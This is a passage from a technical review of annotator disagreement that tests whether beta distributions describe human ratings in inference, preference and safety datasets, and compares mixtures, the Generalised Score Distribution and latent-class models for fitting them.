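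Annotators split less often on the other 4,051 contentious pairs, of which 7.3% had a substantial second curve. Altogether, 524 of the 6,051 pairs had two or more groups. If none of the 8,900 uncontroversial pairs did, those 524 would be 3.5% of the whole collection.

Choosing pairs on which four annotators disagreed can also exaggerate the disagreement, because four people will sometimes disagree by chance. On the contentious pairs, the average standard deviation was 0.76 among the first four annotators and 0.42 among the next 15. The 19 ratings for each pair include those of the first four, who also tended to give higher scores. Four is 21% of 19, so these annotators could form a "second group" by themselves, just above the 0.2 threshold. This probably explains only some of the cases, because the second curve's weight was usually between 0.25 and 0.5.

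Kamath and colleagues selected items in nearly the opposite way. They drew on a test designed to make both effects at least slightly plausible, and they left out questions about causes because people find those harder to judge. Such items are less likely to make people choose between two incompatible readings of a sentence. The researchers suggest that sharp splits in judgements of inference may not arise if the data are chosen well. Neither their result nor Wang and colleagues' is a good estimate of how often annotators split on ordinary items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's 20% is probably the closest of the three, because they didn't select for disagreement, though they did balance their sample across expected answers.

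### Instructions and rescaling

The two studies also defined their sliders differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski told raters to use the centre when the first sentence gives no information about the second. Their example was that a woman being on a beach tells us nothing about whether she has brown hair. Kamath and colleagues instead displayed a guide beside the slider that defined 50 as a "totally even chance", 66 to 84 as "likely" and 85 to 94 as "highly likely". They also gave participants feedback on five practice questions.

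Some of the groups in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study may come from the scale rather than from disagreement about meaning. Suppose two people both think a sentence is probably true but not certain. On Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider, one might choose the centre because the sentence is not necessarily true, and the other might choose a point well to the right because it is likely. Both would be following the instructions, but they would end up in different groups. On Kamath and colleagues' slider, both would probably choose a number between 66 and 84. Wang and colleagues also encouraged agreement by training annotators on examples with known scores and keeping only annotators who came within half a point of those scores at least 75% of the time.

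Rescaling can create groups as well. Suppose two people rate the same 20 pairs on Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's scale, which runs from −50 to 50. The first puts ten pairs at each end. Her ratings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 50, so rescaling turns a rating of 50 into 1. The second puts one pair at each end and the other 18 at the centre. His mean is also 0, but his standard deviation is only 15.8, so a rating of 50 becomes 3.2. If half the raters use the scale like her and half like him, a pair that everyone rates as definitely true (50) will appear to have two groups of ratings, at 1 and 3.2.

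But rescaling can also remove false groups, which is why Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did it. If one person uses the full slider and another makes the same judgements but moves it only half as far, their rescaled ratings will be identical. Kamath and colleagues kept the raw ratings because they thought such differences could be real. Someone who never goes above 95, for instance, may believe that nothing on the list was certain. That argument is stronger for their study, where the numbers had stated meanings, than for one where raters saw no numbers on the slider.

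Rescaled ratings also have no fixed ends, so a beta can't be fitted to them directly. A fair comparison would fit both a single beta and a mixture to the raw slider positions, then score them on held-out ratings of the same item. Because some raters will have moved the slider to an end, the beta would first have to be divided into intervals. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski have published their annotations, so this comparison would need no new data.

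## Ratings of preference and offence: what repeated judgements show

People might split into groups more often when judging what they like or find acceptable than when judging what a sentence implies, because taste and values matter more. Several datasets contain individual judgements of preference or acceptability, but none of the studies discussed below tested how well a beta distribution fits people's ratings, so the evidence on the distribution's shape is indirect.

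### How often preferences conflict

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of AI responses. In MultiPref, annotators either chose a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response separately, and the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a significant preference.

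In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a third dataset, in which people compared two summaries of a Reddit post. They used the judgements of the five annotators who had contributed the most.

| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Answer | Opposed preferences | Stronger split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Better response, slightly or significantly | 39% | 11% |
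| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | A score for each response, on five levels | 24% | 15% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 | Better summary | 49% | 27% |

For the first two datasets, a stronger split means each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. For the Reddit summaries, it means at least 30% of annotators disagreed with the majority. The 49% includes every pair with any disagreement.

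These high rates are not evidence against a single beta. Suppose preferences on every pair followed Beta(1.5, 1.5), cut into five slices from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Among panels of four annotators, 54% would count as diverging and 18% would have significant preferences on both sides. MultiPref's rates are lower, at 39% and 11%. Real pairs vary, and some probably divide people into camps, but one broad hump could produce this much conflict without any camps. A U-shaped beta can also represent significant preferences on both sides, because it puts people near both ends of the scale.

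The Reddit figures rule out the explanation that annotators make random mistakes at the same rate on every pair. If all five judged every pair and each picked the worse summary 12.6% of the time, they would disagree on 49% of pairs, as they did. But they would split three to two on only 12% of pairs, when they actually did so on 27%. Some pairs must therefore be closer calls than others. The same two people can't always have been the minority in these splits, because they would then have agreed with the majority on about 69% of pairs and the other three on about 96%. All five annotators agreed with the majority on between 81% and 87% of pairs.

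High agreement can be just as misleading when panels are small. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted unanimous human verdicts on 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. But only 961 of the comparisons had more than one human judge, and the rest counted as unanimous automatically.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model to predict a normal curve for each response, and another to predict a separate probability for each of HelpSteer2's five scores, which allows any shape. They measured how often each model ranked a pair of responses that strongly divided annotators as more divisive than a pair with high agreement. The five-score model did so about 65% of the time and the normal-curve model 58%, while ordinary reward models were just below the 50% expected by chance. The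 two new models also differed in their training labels and in how they flagged disagreement, so shape may not explain the gap. The five-score model flagged responses likely to receive both the lowest and the highest score, which is again a pattern that a beta can represent.

### A hundred judgements of each conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more judgements per item. They asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 judgements. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as an overall judgement of unsafe. Just over 60% of the overall judgements were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

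A companion set has 990 conversations, rated by people from the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reports that this set averages 72 responses per question.

All 104 raters judged the same 350 conversations, so the share that each rater called unsafe measures how strict that rater is, with a standard error below three percentage points. The distribution of these shares across raters can be compared with a beta. The answers about any one conversation can't, because they estimate only a single number, the share of people who find it unsafe, to within about ten points. If half the raters called a quarter of the conversations unsafe and the other half called three-quarters unsafe, 104 raters would be plenty to reject a beta. Aroyo and colleagues released the individual ratings, so this test wouldn't require new data.

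Two features of the data could distort the result. First, the 19 excluded raters included people who gave every conversation the same label. Some of them had probably stopped reading, but the rule would also remove someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe, and such people belong at the very end of the distribution. Second, a single "yes" to any of the 16 questions marks a conversation as unsafe. A rater who clicks "yes" by mistake on 2% of the questions has a 28% chance of marking a harmless conversation as unsafe, compared with 8% at a 0.5% error rate. Raters who differ slightly in care could therefore appear to differ greatly in strictness.

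The spread across conversations would be a worse test, because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of conversations that earlier raters had labelled safe and unsafe. That selection could itself produce two peaks.

### An index of opposition for small panels

Most datasets of offensive language have only a few ratings per item, and Zhang and Çöltekin designed their index of opposition for panels of that size. They divide the scale into low, middle and high ratings and calculate

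$$\text{index}=2\,\min(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}})\,(1-P_{\text{mid}}),$$

where each $P$ is the share of annotators in that part of the scale. The index is 1 when half the annotators are low and half are high, and 0 when either side is empty. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of 0 and 1 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high.

Wang, Zhang and Choi use a different measure. They add just enough probability to fill the valleys between peaks, then divide the amount added by the new total. They applied it only to AI judges' scores, but it works equally well for people's. The table shows both measures for six populations on a scale from 0 to 4.

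| Shares giving 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Opposition index | Probability added | Can a sliced beta produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, 23%, 25%, 23%, 14% | 0.56 | 0 | Yes |
| 20% each | 0.64 | 0 | Yes |
| 50%, 0, 0, 0, 50% | 1 | 0.60 | Almost exactly |
| 0, 50%, 0, 50%, 0 | 1 | 0.33 | No |
| 10%, 35%, 10%, 35%, 10% | 0.81 | 0.20 | No |
| 0, 0, 80%, 0, 20% | 0 | 0.17 | No |

Neither measure shows whether a beta is adequate. The index is 1 for both camps at the ends of the scale and moderate camps, but a beta can represent only the former. The index is 0 for the last population, which includes a group of enthusiasts, even though no beta fits it. A single hump has an index of 0.56, so a middling value doesn't show that people have formed camps.

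Zhang and Çöltekin used three existing datasets. The first has about 35,800 texts rated for offensiveness on three levels, with an average of four ratings each. The second has 5,990 texts rated for hate speech, also on three levels, with about 11 ratings each. The third has about 106,000 texts rated for toxicity on five levels, most of them by five people each.

The first two datasets use a three-level scale, so they could not be used to rule out a beta even with thousands of ratings per text. The three shares must sum to one, which leaves two free to vary, and a beta has two parameters. When a beta is cut into three equal slices, those parameters can put anywhere from almost nobody (a U shape) to nearly everyone (a hump) in the middle slice, and can divide the rest between the ends in any proportion. A beta can therefore match any three shares that are all above zero. Only the toxicity ratings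 have enough levels to show a shape that a beta can't take.

The researchers trained models to predict the spread of ratings from the text alone. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was roughly 0.3 to 0.45. The models could distinguish texts with no opposition from those with a moderate amount, but when the observed index was close to 1, they predicted only about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that the models underpredict here because such texts are rare, a few stray ratings can inflate the index, and the text doesn't reveal the annotators' ideology or experience.

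Even an accurate model would predict values below the highest observed ones. The most even split among five annotators is three to two, which gives an index of 0.8. Many panels that split this way come from populations with one broad hump, so the best prediction for those texts is well below 0.8. High values are rare, but their frequency is a poor estimate of how many texts divide the population, because the index depends heavily on panel size.

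### Why group differences rarely produce two peaks

Researchers often compare demographic groups to find out whether annotators disagree systematically. A difference between groups can be real and important without giving the whole population's distribution of ratings two peaks.

Suppose two equally large groups have normal distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, one centred $d$ below a point $c$ and the other $d$ above it. The second derivative of a normal curve at a distance $d$ from its centre is

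$$f''=\frac{f}{s^2}\left(\frac{d^2}{s^2}-1\right),$$

where $f$ is the height of the curve there. At $c$, this expression is the same for both groups. Their sum therefore has a trough at $c$ only if $d$ is greater than $s$, which means that the two averages must differ by more than $2s$. If they are closer, the sum has a single peak at $c$.

Suppose two groups have averages 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The averages would have to be more than 0.5 apart for the combined ratings to have two peaks. The difference between the groups contributes 0.0025 of the total variance of 0.065, or about 4%. If the 104 raters in DICES were split into two such groups of 52, the difference would just reach statistical significance. A study could therefore correctly report that two groups disagree even though a distribution with a single peak describes everyone's ratings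 well.

Smaller groups have to be even further from the majority to produce a second peak. If one group is 10% of the population, its average must be about 3.3 standard deviations from the majority's, or 0.83 of the scale in this example. A minority closer than that produces a shoulder or a longer tail. A beta can still fit badly if the tail runs in the wrong direction, but a test for two peaks would not detect this.

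Some of the demographic differences in DICES are in how closely raters within a group agree, and these can't create a second peak by themselves. For example, the sum of two normal curves with the same centre and different widths always has one peak. Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did on a standard measure of agreement between raters, but white raters agreed most on two other measures, including the share of the group that chose its most popular answer.

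A lack of demographic differences doesn't rule out camps either. For instance, people may divide over how much detail they want in an answer, with the same mix of ages and nationalities on each side.

### When the options hide a disagreement

The largest survey of preferences, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), showed 15,000 people in five countries a random 20 of 60 everyday prompts, so about 5,000 people saw each prompt. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses: two that represented opposite values, such as traditional and secular, one that was balanced, and an AI model's default answer. The researchers scored the opposed responses 0 and 1 and the balanced one 0.5, left out the default, and averaged each person's scores. In every country, these averages were widely spread, with a single peak near the balanced score.

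This is weaker evidence against camps than one would expect from a survey this large. About 70% of the prompts concerned two value dimensions, so each person saw roughly seven prompts on each if the researchers divided them equally. If all participants had identical preferences and were equally likely to choose any of the three scored responses, their averages over seven choices would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Two camps with true averages of 0.4 and 0.6 would merge into one peak, because they are less than two standard deviations (0.3) apart.

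The same calculation weakens the evidence for variety. The researchers note that many people's scores lie clearly in each of the four quadrants formed by the two dimensions. Even if all participants were identical, about 17% would land in each quadrant by chance. The survey would be more informative about the distribution's shape if the researchers separated this random variation from lasting differences between people.

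In ordinary preference datasets, the responses on offer may hide disagreement completely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 AI models and found that, in 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four responses expressed traditional values, or none expressed "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. Someone who wants a religious answer to a question about grief can't show that preference by choosing among four secular ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset (2024)* recruited 1,500 people from many countries and focused on controversial topics, but standard training methods struggled to learn these value differences from it because the responses were too similar.

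Zhang, Milli and colleagues then built their own dataset, Community Alignment, by asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values. It has over 233,000 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. Splits should be easier to find there, but because the researchers chose the responses to bring them out, the rate of splits would overstate how often people disagree about a typical chatbot's answers.

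### Values, instructions or carelessness

If annotators split into two groups, the groups may have different values or tastes, they may have understood the question differently, or one group may not have been paying attention. These explanations can produce identical ratings, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of diverging pairs by hand and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and vague prompts in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the AI's response, which some annotators may miss or consider minor, appeared in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' errors.

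That may well be right, but the method can't establish it, because they classified only pairs on which people disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so pairs with full agreement might have shown the same differences just as often.

Stable tastes would be easier to detect when each person judges many items. MultiPref's annotators judged an average of 225 pairs each, so researchers could check whether the people who chose the shorter response on one pair usually did so on others, a pattern that random clicking wouldn't produce. Written reasons also help distinguish taste from random clicking, and 44% of the annotations in Community Alignment include them.

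Misunderstood instructions are harder to distinguish from different values, because both can produce consistent ratings. In DICES, an expert label disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4% the reverse happened. Accidental "yes" answers can't explain this, since they would make the raters look stricter than the expert. The experts came from the group that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have applied rules that ordinary raters didn't know or didn't accept. Giving a random half of the raters clearer rules could separate these possibilities. If the gap closed for that half, the original instructions were probably the cause.

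Zhang and Çöltekin give an example of a disagreement that such rules might settle. A comment criticised men who use insulting words for their girlfriends, and two of five annotators called it offensive, perhaps because it repeated the words. The annotators might have agreed if the instructions had covered quoted insults. Six annotators split evenly over a tweet that mocked Donald Trump on April Fools' Day, and such an instruction would help less there.

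Careless raters often work unusually fast. Aroyo and colleagues checked how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds per conversation. They acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design needs more work. Raters who click at random spread their ratings over the whole scale, so they don't form a camp. Those who always choose the same option can create a false peak, but they are easier to detect.

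Asking people the same question again would help distinguish people with firm preferences from people who are undecided. Suppose half of all answers favour A. If half the population always prefers A and half always prefers B, everyone will repeat their first answer, but if everyone is undecided, only about half will. Dong and colleagues had no repeated judgements from the Reddit annotators, so they couldn't measure consistency.

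Two answers per person still wouldn't show whether a beta distribution is wrong, because no other distribution could fit such data better. People may also remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more decided than they are.

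## Parametric families with more freedom

Some alternatives to the beta distribution also have two parameters but use a different formula, while others add parameters. Adding parameters helps more than changing the formula, but estimating them takes more ratings than most items have.

### Two other curves on the unit interval

The Kumaraswamy distribution has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the density

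$$f(x)=ab\,x^{a-1}(1-x^a)^{b-1}.$$

Its main advantage is convenience. The share of the population at or below $x$ is $1-(1-x^a)^b$, so it is easy to simulate and to cut into slices. But it is no remedy for the beta's limited shapes. The slope of its log-density is

$$\frac{(a-1)-(ab-1)\,x^a}{x(1-x^a)},$$

and because $x^a$ only rises, the numerator can cross zero only once. The result is the same catalogue of shapes that the beta has. For the two-group population, half at 0.25 and half at 0.75, the Kumaraswamy with the same mean and variance has $a$ = 1.46 and $b$ = 1.53 (no simple formula gives these, so they have to be found numerically). It has one peak, at 0.51.

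The logit-normal distribution looks more promising because it can have two interior peaks. It assumes that the logit of $x$, which is $\ln(x/(1-x))$, follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The density is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{x(1-x)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\operatorname{logit}x-m)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

and its turning points are the solutions of

$$\operatorname{logit}x=m+s^2(2x-1).$$

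This equation can have three solutions, one at a trough and one at a peak on each side of it. When $m$ = 0, that happens if $s^2$ is above 2. To put the peaks at 0.25 and 0.75, $s^2$ must be 2.2, and the density at 0.5 is then only 1.3% lower than at the peaks, which is too small a dip to suggest two groups of annotators.

Fitting makes the problem worse. Maximum likelihood sets $m$ and $s^2$ to the mean and variance of the observed logits. In the two-group population the logits are −1.1 and 1.1, so $s^2$ is 1.2 and the fitted curve has a single peak at 0.5. Matching the mean and variance of the ratings instead gives an $s^2$ of about 1.7, which is still too low for two peaks. The maximum likelihood fit has two peaks only when the groups are further apart than about 0.2 and 0.8, and even then the peaks are in the wrong places. For example, groups at 0.1 and 0.9 give peaks at about 0.01 and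 0.99. Ratings of exactly 0 or 1 also have infinite logits, so they need the same adjustments as with a beta.

### The Generalised Score Distribution

Video quality researchers usually ask people to rate clips from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and some of them have designed a two-parameter distribution for that scale. Janowski, Ćmiel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Generalized Score Distribution*, and Ćmiel, Nawała and colleagues (2022) proved its main properties in *Generalised Score Distribution*. A version exists for scales of other lengths.

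Its first parameter is the mean rating, $\psi$. On a five-point scale with that mean, the variance $V$ must lie between

$$V_{\min}=(\lceil\psi\rceil-\psi)(\psi-\lfloor\psi\rfloor)\quad\text{and}\quad V_{\max}=(\psi-1)(5-\psi),$$

where $\lceil\psi\rceil$ and $\lfloor\psi\rfloor$ are $\psi$ rounded up and down. The second parameter, $\rho=(V_{\max}-V)/(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$, is 1 when people agree as closely as the mean allows and 0 when they are all at the two ends. Both parameters can be calculated directly from the mean and variance of the ratings, though maximum likelihood works too.

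The formula for the five shares depends on the variance. If $V$ is above $V_{\max}/4$, the rating minus one follows a beta-binomial distribution with four trials, so a beta is still doing the work. If $V$ is lower, write $t=(\psi-1)/4$ for the position of the mean on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of people who give rating $k$ is then

$$P(k)=\lambda\,\max(0,\,1-|k-\psi|)+(1-\lambda)\binom{4}{k-1}\,t^{\,k-1}(1-t)^{5-k}.$$

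The first term is the narrowest distribution with mean $\psi$, and the second is an ordinary binomial. The weight $\lambda$ gives the mixture the right variance. This helps video researchers because most well-run video tests produce ratings with a smaller variance than the binomial, which a beta-binomial can't have.

This distribution doesn't help when annotators split into camps. Panel B's ratings, renumbered from 1 to 5, are half 2s and half 4s, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. That variance equals $V_{\max}/4$, so the fitted distribution is the plain binomial, with shares of 6%, 25%, 38%, 25% and 6%. It puts 38% of people at the midpoint, where the panel has none, compared with 25% for the sliced beta. Ćmiel and colleagues intended the shares to change direction at most once, and they warn that the distribution will probably fail where there are evident subgroups of observers. The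 one exception they make is "love or hate", where people gather at the two ends, but a beta can represent that too.

### How the two-parameter families fit real ratings

Janowski and colleagues claim that the distribution describes scores from video tests correctly "with probability of 99.7%". They used more than 1,800 clips, with 24 to 213 ratings each. It is easy to read too much into that figure, because many wrong distributions will pass a test with only 24 ratings.

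*Generalised Score Distribution* (Nawała, Janowski and colleagues, 2022) reports a fuller test, covering 33 experiments and about 1.2 million ratings. Results from the 24 experiments that closely followed recommended practice were consistent with the new distribution but not with two versions of the normal curve. The new distribution fitted poorly once the test included experiments that followed the practice less closely, and it also failed to fit ratings of films.

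Of these data, film ratings are the closest to preferences, since they depend on taste rather than on how blurred a picture is. But the failure doesn't show that film audiences split into camps. The larger of the two film datasets has about 270 ratings per film, compared with about 30 per item in the recommended experiments, so the test could detect much smaller errors there. The film data make up about 85% of the 1.2 million ratings, so most of the evidence in this study counts against the distribution.

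Nawała and colleagues didn't compare it with a sliced beta, but Saupe, Rusek and colleagues (2024) did in *Maximum entropy and quantized metric models for absolute category ratings*. Two of them had also worked on the Generalised Score Distribution. They fitted six two-parameter models to 10,073 images with about 107 crowdsourced ratings each, and to 864 videos with 24 laboratory ratings each. The table shows how often a goodness-of-fit test rejected each model at the 5% level.

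| Model | Images rejected | Videos rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-logistic | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Logistic | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Normal | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Beta | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Generalised Score Distribution | 27.7% | 2.1% |

The logit-logistic is closely related to the logit-normal. The maximum entropy model is the most even set of five shares with a given mean and variance. The continuous curves, including the beta, are each cut into five slices.

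This is the best evidence in favour of a single beta so far. It is much stronger than the 93% pass rate in *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images*, which rested on about 16 ratings per question. With 107 ratings, the test would almost always reject a beta for a population with shares of 10%, 35%, 10%, 35% and 10%. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true betas, only about 3% of the images depart from a beta in a way that is this easy to detect. If it wrongly rejects fewer, as the low rates for the videos suggest it might, the figure could be as high as 7.6%. People broadly agree on image quality, though, so the result may not carry over to preferences between AI answers.

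The normal model can produce one shape that a beta can't, with peaks at both ends and in the middle, because values below 1.5 on the underlying scale all become a 1 and values above 4.5 all become a 5. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the shares of ratings 1 to 5 are about 23%, 17%, 20%, 17% and 23%. The model still can't produce peaks at 2 and 4.

When an item has few ratings, a fitted distribution with a small number of parameters can estimate the population's ratings better than the raw share of people at each rating. Nawała and colleagues drew samples of 12, 24 and 50 ratings from items with at least 144, and their fitted distribution usually described the full set better than the sample's shares did. The advantage seems modest, since Saupe and colleagues found that their logit-logistic model with 20 ratings predicted the remaining ratings about as well as the raw shares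 from 22 ratings.

### Separate shares for the ends of the scale

The zero-and-one-inflated beta has four parameters. A share $p_0$ of the population sits at exactly 0, a share $p_1$ at exactly 1, and the rest follow a beta:

$$P(x=0)=p_0,\qquad P(x=1)=p_1,\qquad f(x)=(1-p_0-p_1)\,\mathrm{Beta}(x;\alpha,\beta)\ \text{ for } 0<x<1.$$

The zero-and-one-inflated beta is easy to fit because its likelihood separates into two parts. The estimates of $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the observed shares of 0s and 1s, and the researcher fits the beta to the remaining ratings in the usual way.

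This model can represent the population with 80% of people around 0.5 and 20% at 1, which no single beta can. Setting $p_1$ to 0.2 and fitting a narrow hump to everyone else captures the enthusiasts without implying critics who don't exist. The model can also describe groups at both ends with a third in the middle. It fails when people answer close to 0 or 1 but not exactly there, because an enthusiast who gives 0.95 is counted in the beta component. On a five-point scale, it has four parameters, as many as there are freely varying answer shares, so it is no simpler than listing the shares themselves.

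For yes-probabilities, a researcher can't observe $p_0$ directly. In the two-group population, 22% of people would answer no three times in a row, although nobody in it always says no. The model has to jointly estimate the share of people who never say yes and the share who happened not to in this sample. With four parameters, that takes at least four answers per person.

### Mixtures of two betas

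A mixture of two betas has the density

$$f(x)=w\,\mathrm{Beta}(x;\alpha_1,\beta_1)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{Beta}(x;\alpha_2,\beta_2),$$

where $w$ is the weight of the first component. That makes five parameters. If two equal camps have centres at 0.25 and 0.75 and standard deviations of 0.05, the components are Beta(18.5, 55.5) and Beta(55.5, 18.5). A mixture can also combine a peak at one end with another in the interior, or give a population with a high mean a long tail towards 1. If one component is a U and the other a hump, it can have peaks at both ends and in the middle.

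Pinitas and Maglogiannis had only three or six ratings for each time window, which is far too few to estimate five parameters. Five-point scales are also a problem, however many people answer. The shares of the five answers add up to 100%, so only four can vary freely, and different sets of the five parameters can fit equally well.

### Fitting a mixture by expectation-maximisation

If researchers knew which component each rating came from, they could fit the two betas separately. Expectation-maximisation (EM) deals with this missing information by starting from a guess at the parameters and then alternating between two steps.

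1. In the expectation step, calculate the probability that each rating came from each component. For the first component this is

$$r(x)=\frac{w f_1(x)}{w f_1(x)+(1-w)f_2(x)}.$$

2. In the maximisation step, refit each component to all the ratings, with each rating weighted by that probability. The new $w$ is the average of $r(x)$.

The steps repeat until the parameters stop changing. With exact calculations, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. For beta distributions, the second step has no closed-form solution, so researchers either maximise the weighted likelihood numerically or use weighted moment matching as an approximation.

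For the two-group population, with $w$ = 0.5, the starting guesses are Beta(2, 4) for the low component and Beta(4, 2) for the high one. At 0.25, the low component's density is nine times the high component's, so each annotator there belongs to the low component with probability 0.9. For annotators at 0.75, that probability is 0.1. The low component's new mean is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30 and its new variance is 0.0225, so moment matching gives Beta(2.5, 5.8). The high component is always the mirror image of the low one.

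| Round | Probability that someone at 0.25 is in the low component | New mean of the low component | New low component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | Beta(2.5, 5.8) |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.263 | Beta(8.1, 22.7) |
| 3 | above 0.999999 | 0.250 | Parameters add up to about 7 million |

EM found both groups within three rounds, despite a poor starting guess. But if both components start out identical, every probability is 0.5, both components get the same update, and EM ends with two copies of the single beta. Other starting points can lead to a mediocre fit that no small change improves. Researchers therefore usually run EM from many starting points and keep the best result.

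### Collapse, swapped labels and the number of components

The third round also shows how a fit can collapse. The low component has shrunk almost to a single point, and its density there grows without limit as it narrows. That is correct in this example, because everyone in the group is at 0.25. In real data, one component can collapse in the same way onto a single person's rating while the other spreads out to cover everyone else. The likelihood of that fit is infinite, so maximum likelihood selects it over any sensible description of the population. Collapse is more likely when many slider ratings fall on the same value.

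One solution is to set a minimum spread for each component or use a prior that makes very narrow components unlikely. Another is to divide the scale into intervals and use the probability of each interval instead of the height of the curve. A probability can't exceed 1, so the likelihood stays finite.

Exchanging the two components leaves the density unchanged, so the low camp may be component 1 in one fit and component 2 in another. Averaging such fits without matching the labels would put both components at 0.5. Sorting the components by their means usually fixes this, unless the means are close together. Even after sorting, the low component on one item may consist of entirely different annotators from the low component on the next.

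Deciding how many components to use is harder. An extra component never worsens the best fit to the training data, so researchers need a penalty for added parameters. A second beta adds three parameters, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires it to raise the log-likelihood by at least $1.5\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of ratings. Akaike's criterion (AIC) requires a rise of 3, whatever the sample size.

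Suppose the true camps are Beta(3, 9) and Beta(9, 3), two broad humps with a clear dip between them. The mixture gains about 0.11 in log-likelihood per rating over the best single beta. On average, it would need roughly 28 ratings to have the better AIC and 55 to have the better BIC. Tight camps need far fewer, since the gain for the pair with standard deviations of 0.05 is 0.79 per rating. The standard likelihood-ratio test isn't reliable here, because the second component's parameters have no effect when its weight is zero. Simulating data from the fitted single beta gives a more reliable threshold, and predicting held-out ratings, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did, requires no penalty for extra parameters.

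### Latent-class models

When the data are yes/no answers, a simpler kind of mixture assumes $m$ groups, or latent classes, whose members all have the same yes-probability. If class $g$ has share $w_g$ and yes-probability $p_g$, the chance of $k$ yes answers out of $K$ is

$$P(k)=\sum_{g=1}^{m} w_g\binom{K}{k}p_g^{\,k}(1-p_g)^{K-k}.$$

With $m$ classes, the model has $m$ yes-probabilities and $m-1$ free shares, or $2m-1$ parameters. $K$ answers per unit determine only $K$ moments, so $K$ must be at least $2m-1$. Two classes need three answers per unit, three need five, and four need seven.

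That many answers is also enough. Suppose two $m$-class models have the same first $2m-1$ moments. Together they have at most $2m$ distinct yes-probabilities. For each of these values, there is a polynomial of degree at most $2m-1$ that equals 1 there and 0 at all the others, so its average under each model is the share of people at that value. Because the moments are equal, these averages are equal too, so the shares match at every value and the models are the same.

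For two classes, the fit takes only a few lines. The two yes-probabilities are the roots of some quadratic $x^2-sx+q=0$. Each root satisfies $x^2=sx-q$, and averaging this over the population, before and after multiplying it by $x$, gives

$$m_2=s\,m_1-q,\qquad m_3=s\,m_2-q\,m_1.$$

The first three moments of the two-group population are 0.5, 0.3125 and 0.21875. Solving the equations gives $s$ = 1 and $q$ = 0.1875, and the roots of $x^2-x+0.1875$ are 0.25 and 0.75. The mean, 0.5, is halfway between them, so each class has half the people.

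With only two answers per unit, the third moment can't be estimated, so the solution isn't unique. For example, a population with 80% of people at 0.375 and 20% at 1, who always say yes, has the same mean and second moment as its mirror image, with 80% at 0.625 and 20% at 0, who never say yes. The data therefore can't distinguish the two populations.

Real data add sampling error. With three answers from each of 100 people, the standard error of each estimated yes-probability is about 0.10, and it takes about 1,000 people to reduce this to 0.03. In small samples, the roots can fall outside 0 to 1. EM avoids this because its second step sets each yes-probability to a weighted share of yes answers.

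### Whether a component is a group of people

A two-component model can fit well even when there aren't two kinds of annotator. The two-class fit above used only the first three moments, and Beta(1.5, 1.5) has the same three. A researcher with three answers per person from that single-humped population would find the same two classes, at 0.25 and 0.75, and the model would fit perfectly. The $2m-1$ condition guarantees that only one two-class model fits, but not that the population has two classes.

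Graded ratings don't remove the problem. Because $x+(1-x)=1$, every beta density can be written as a mixture of two others:

$$\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)+\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta+1).$$

The Beta(4.2, 1.8) fitted to the ten ratings at the start, which has one lopsided hump, is therefore identical to 70% Beta(5.2, 1.8) plus 30% Beta(4.2, 2.8). Someone could describe the population as a majority with an average of 0.74 and a more sceptical minority with an average of 0.60. No number of ratings could refute this, since both descriptions give the same curve. A penalty for extra parameters would favour the single beta here. But when the real curve is skewed in a way that a beta can't match, the mixture is selected despite the penalty because it fits the tail better, whether or not the people in the tail have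 anything in common.

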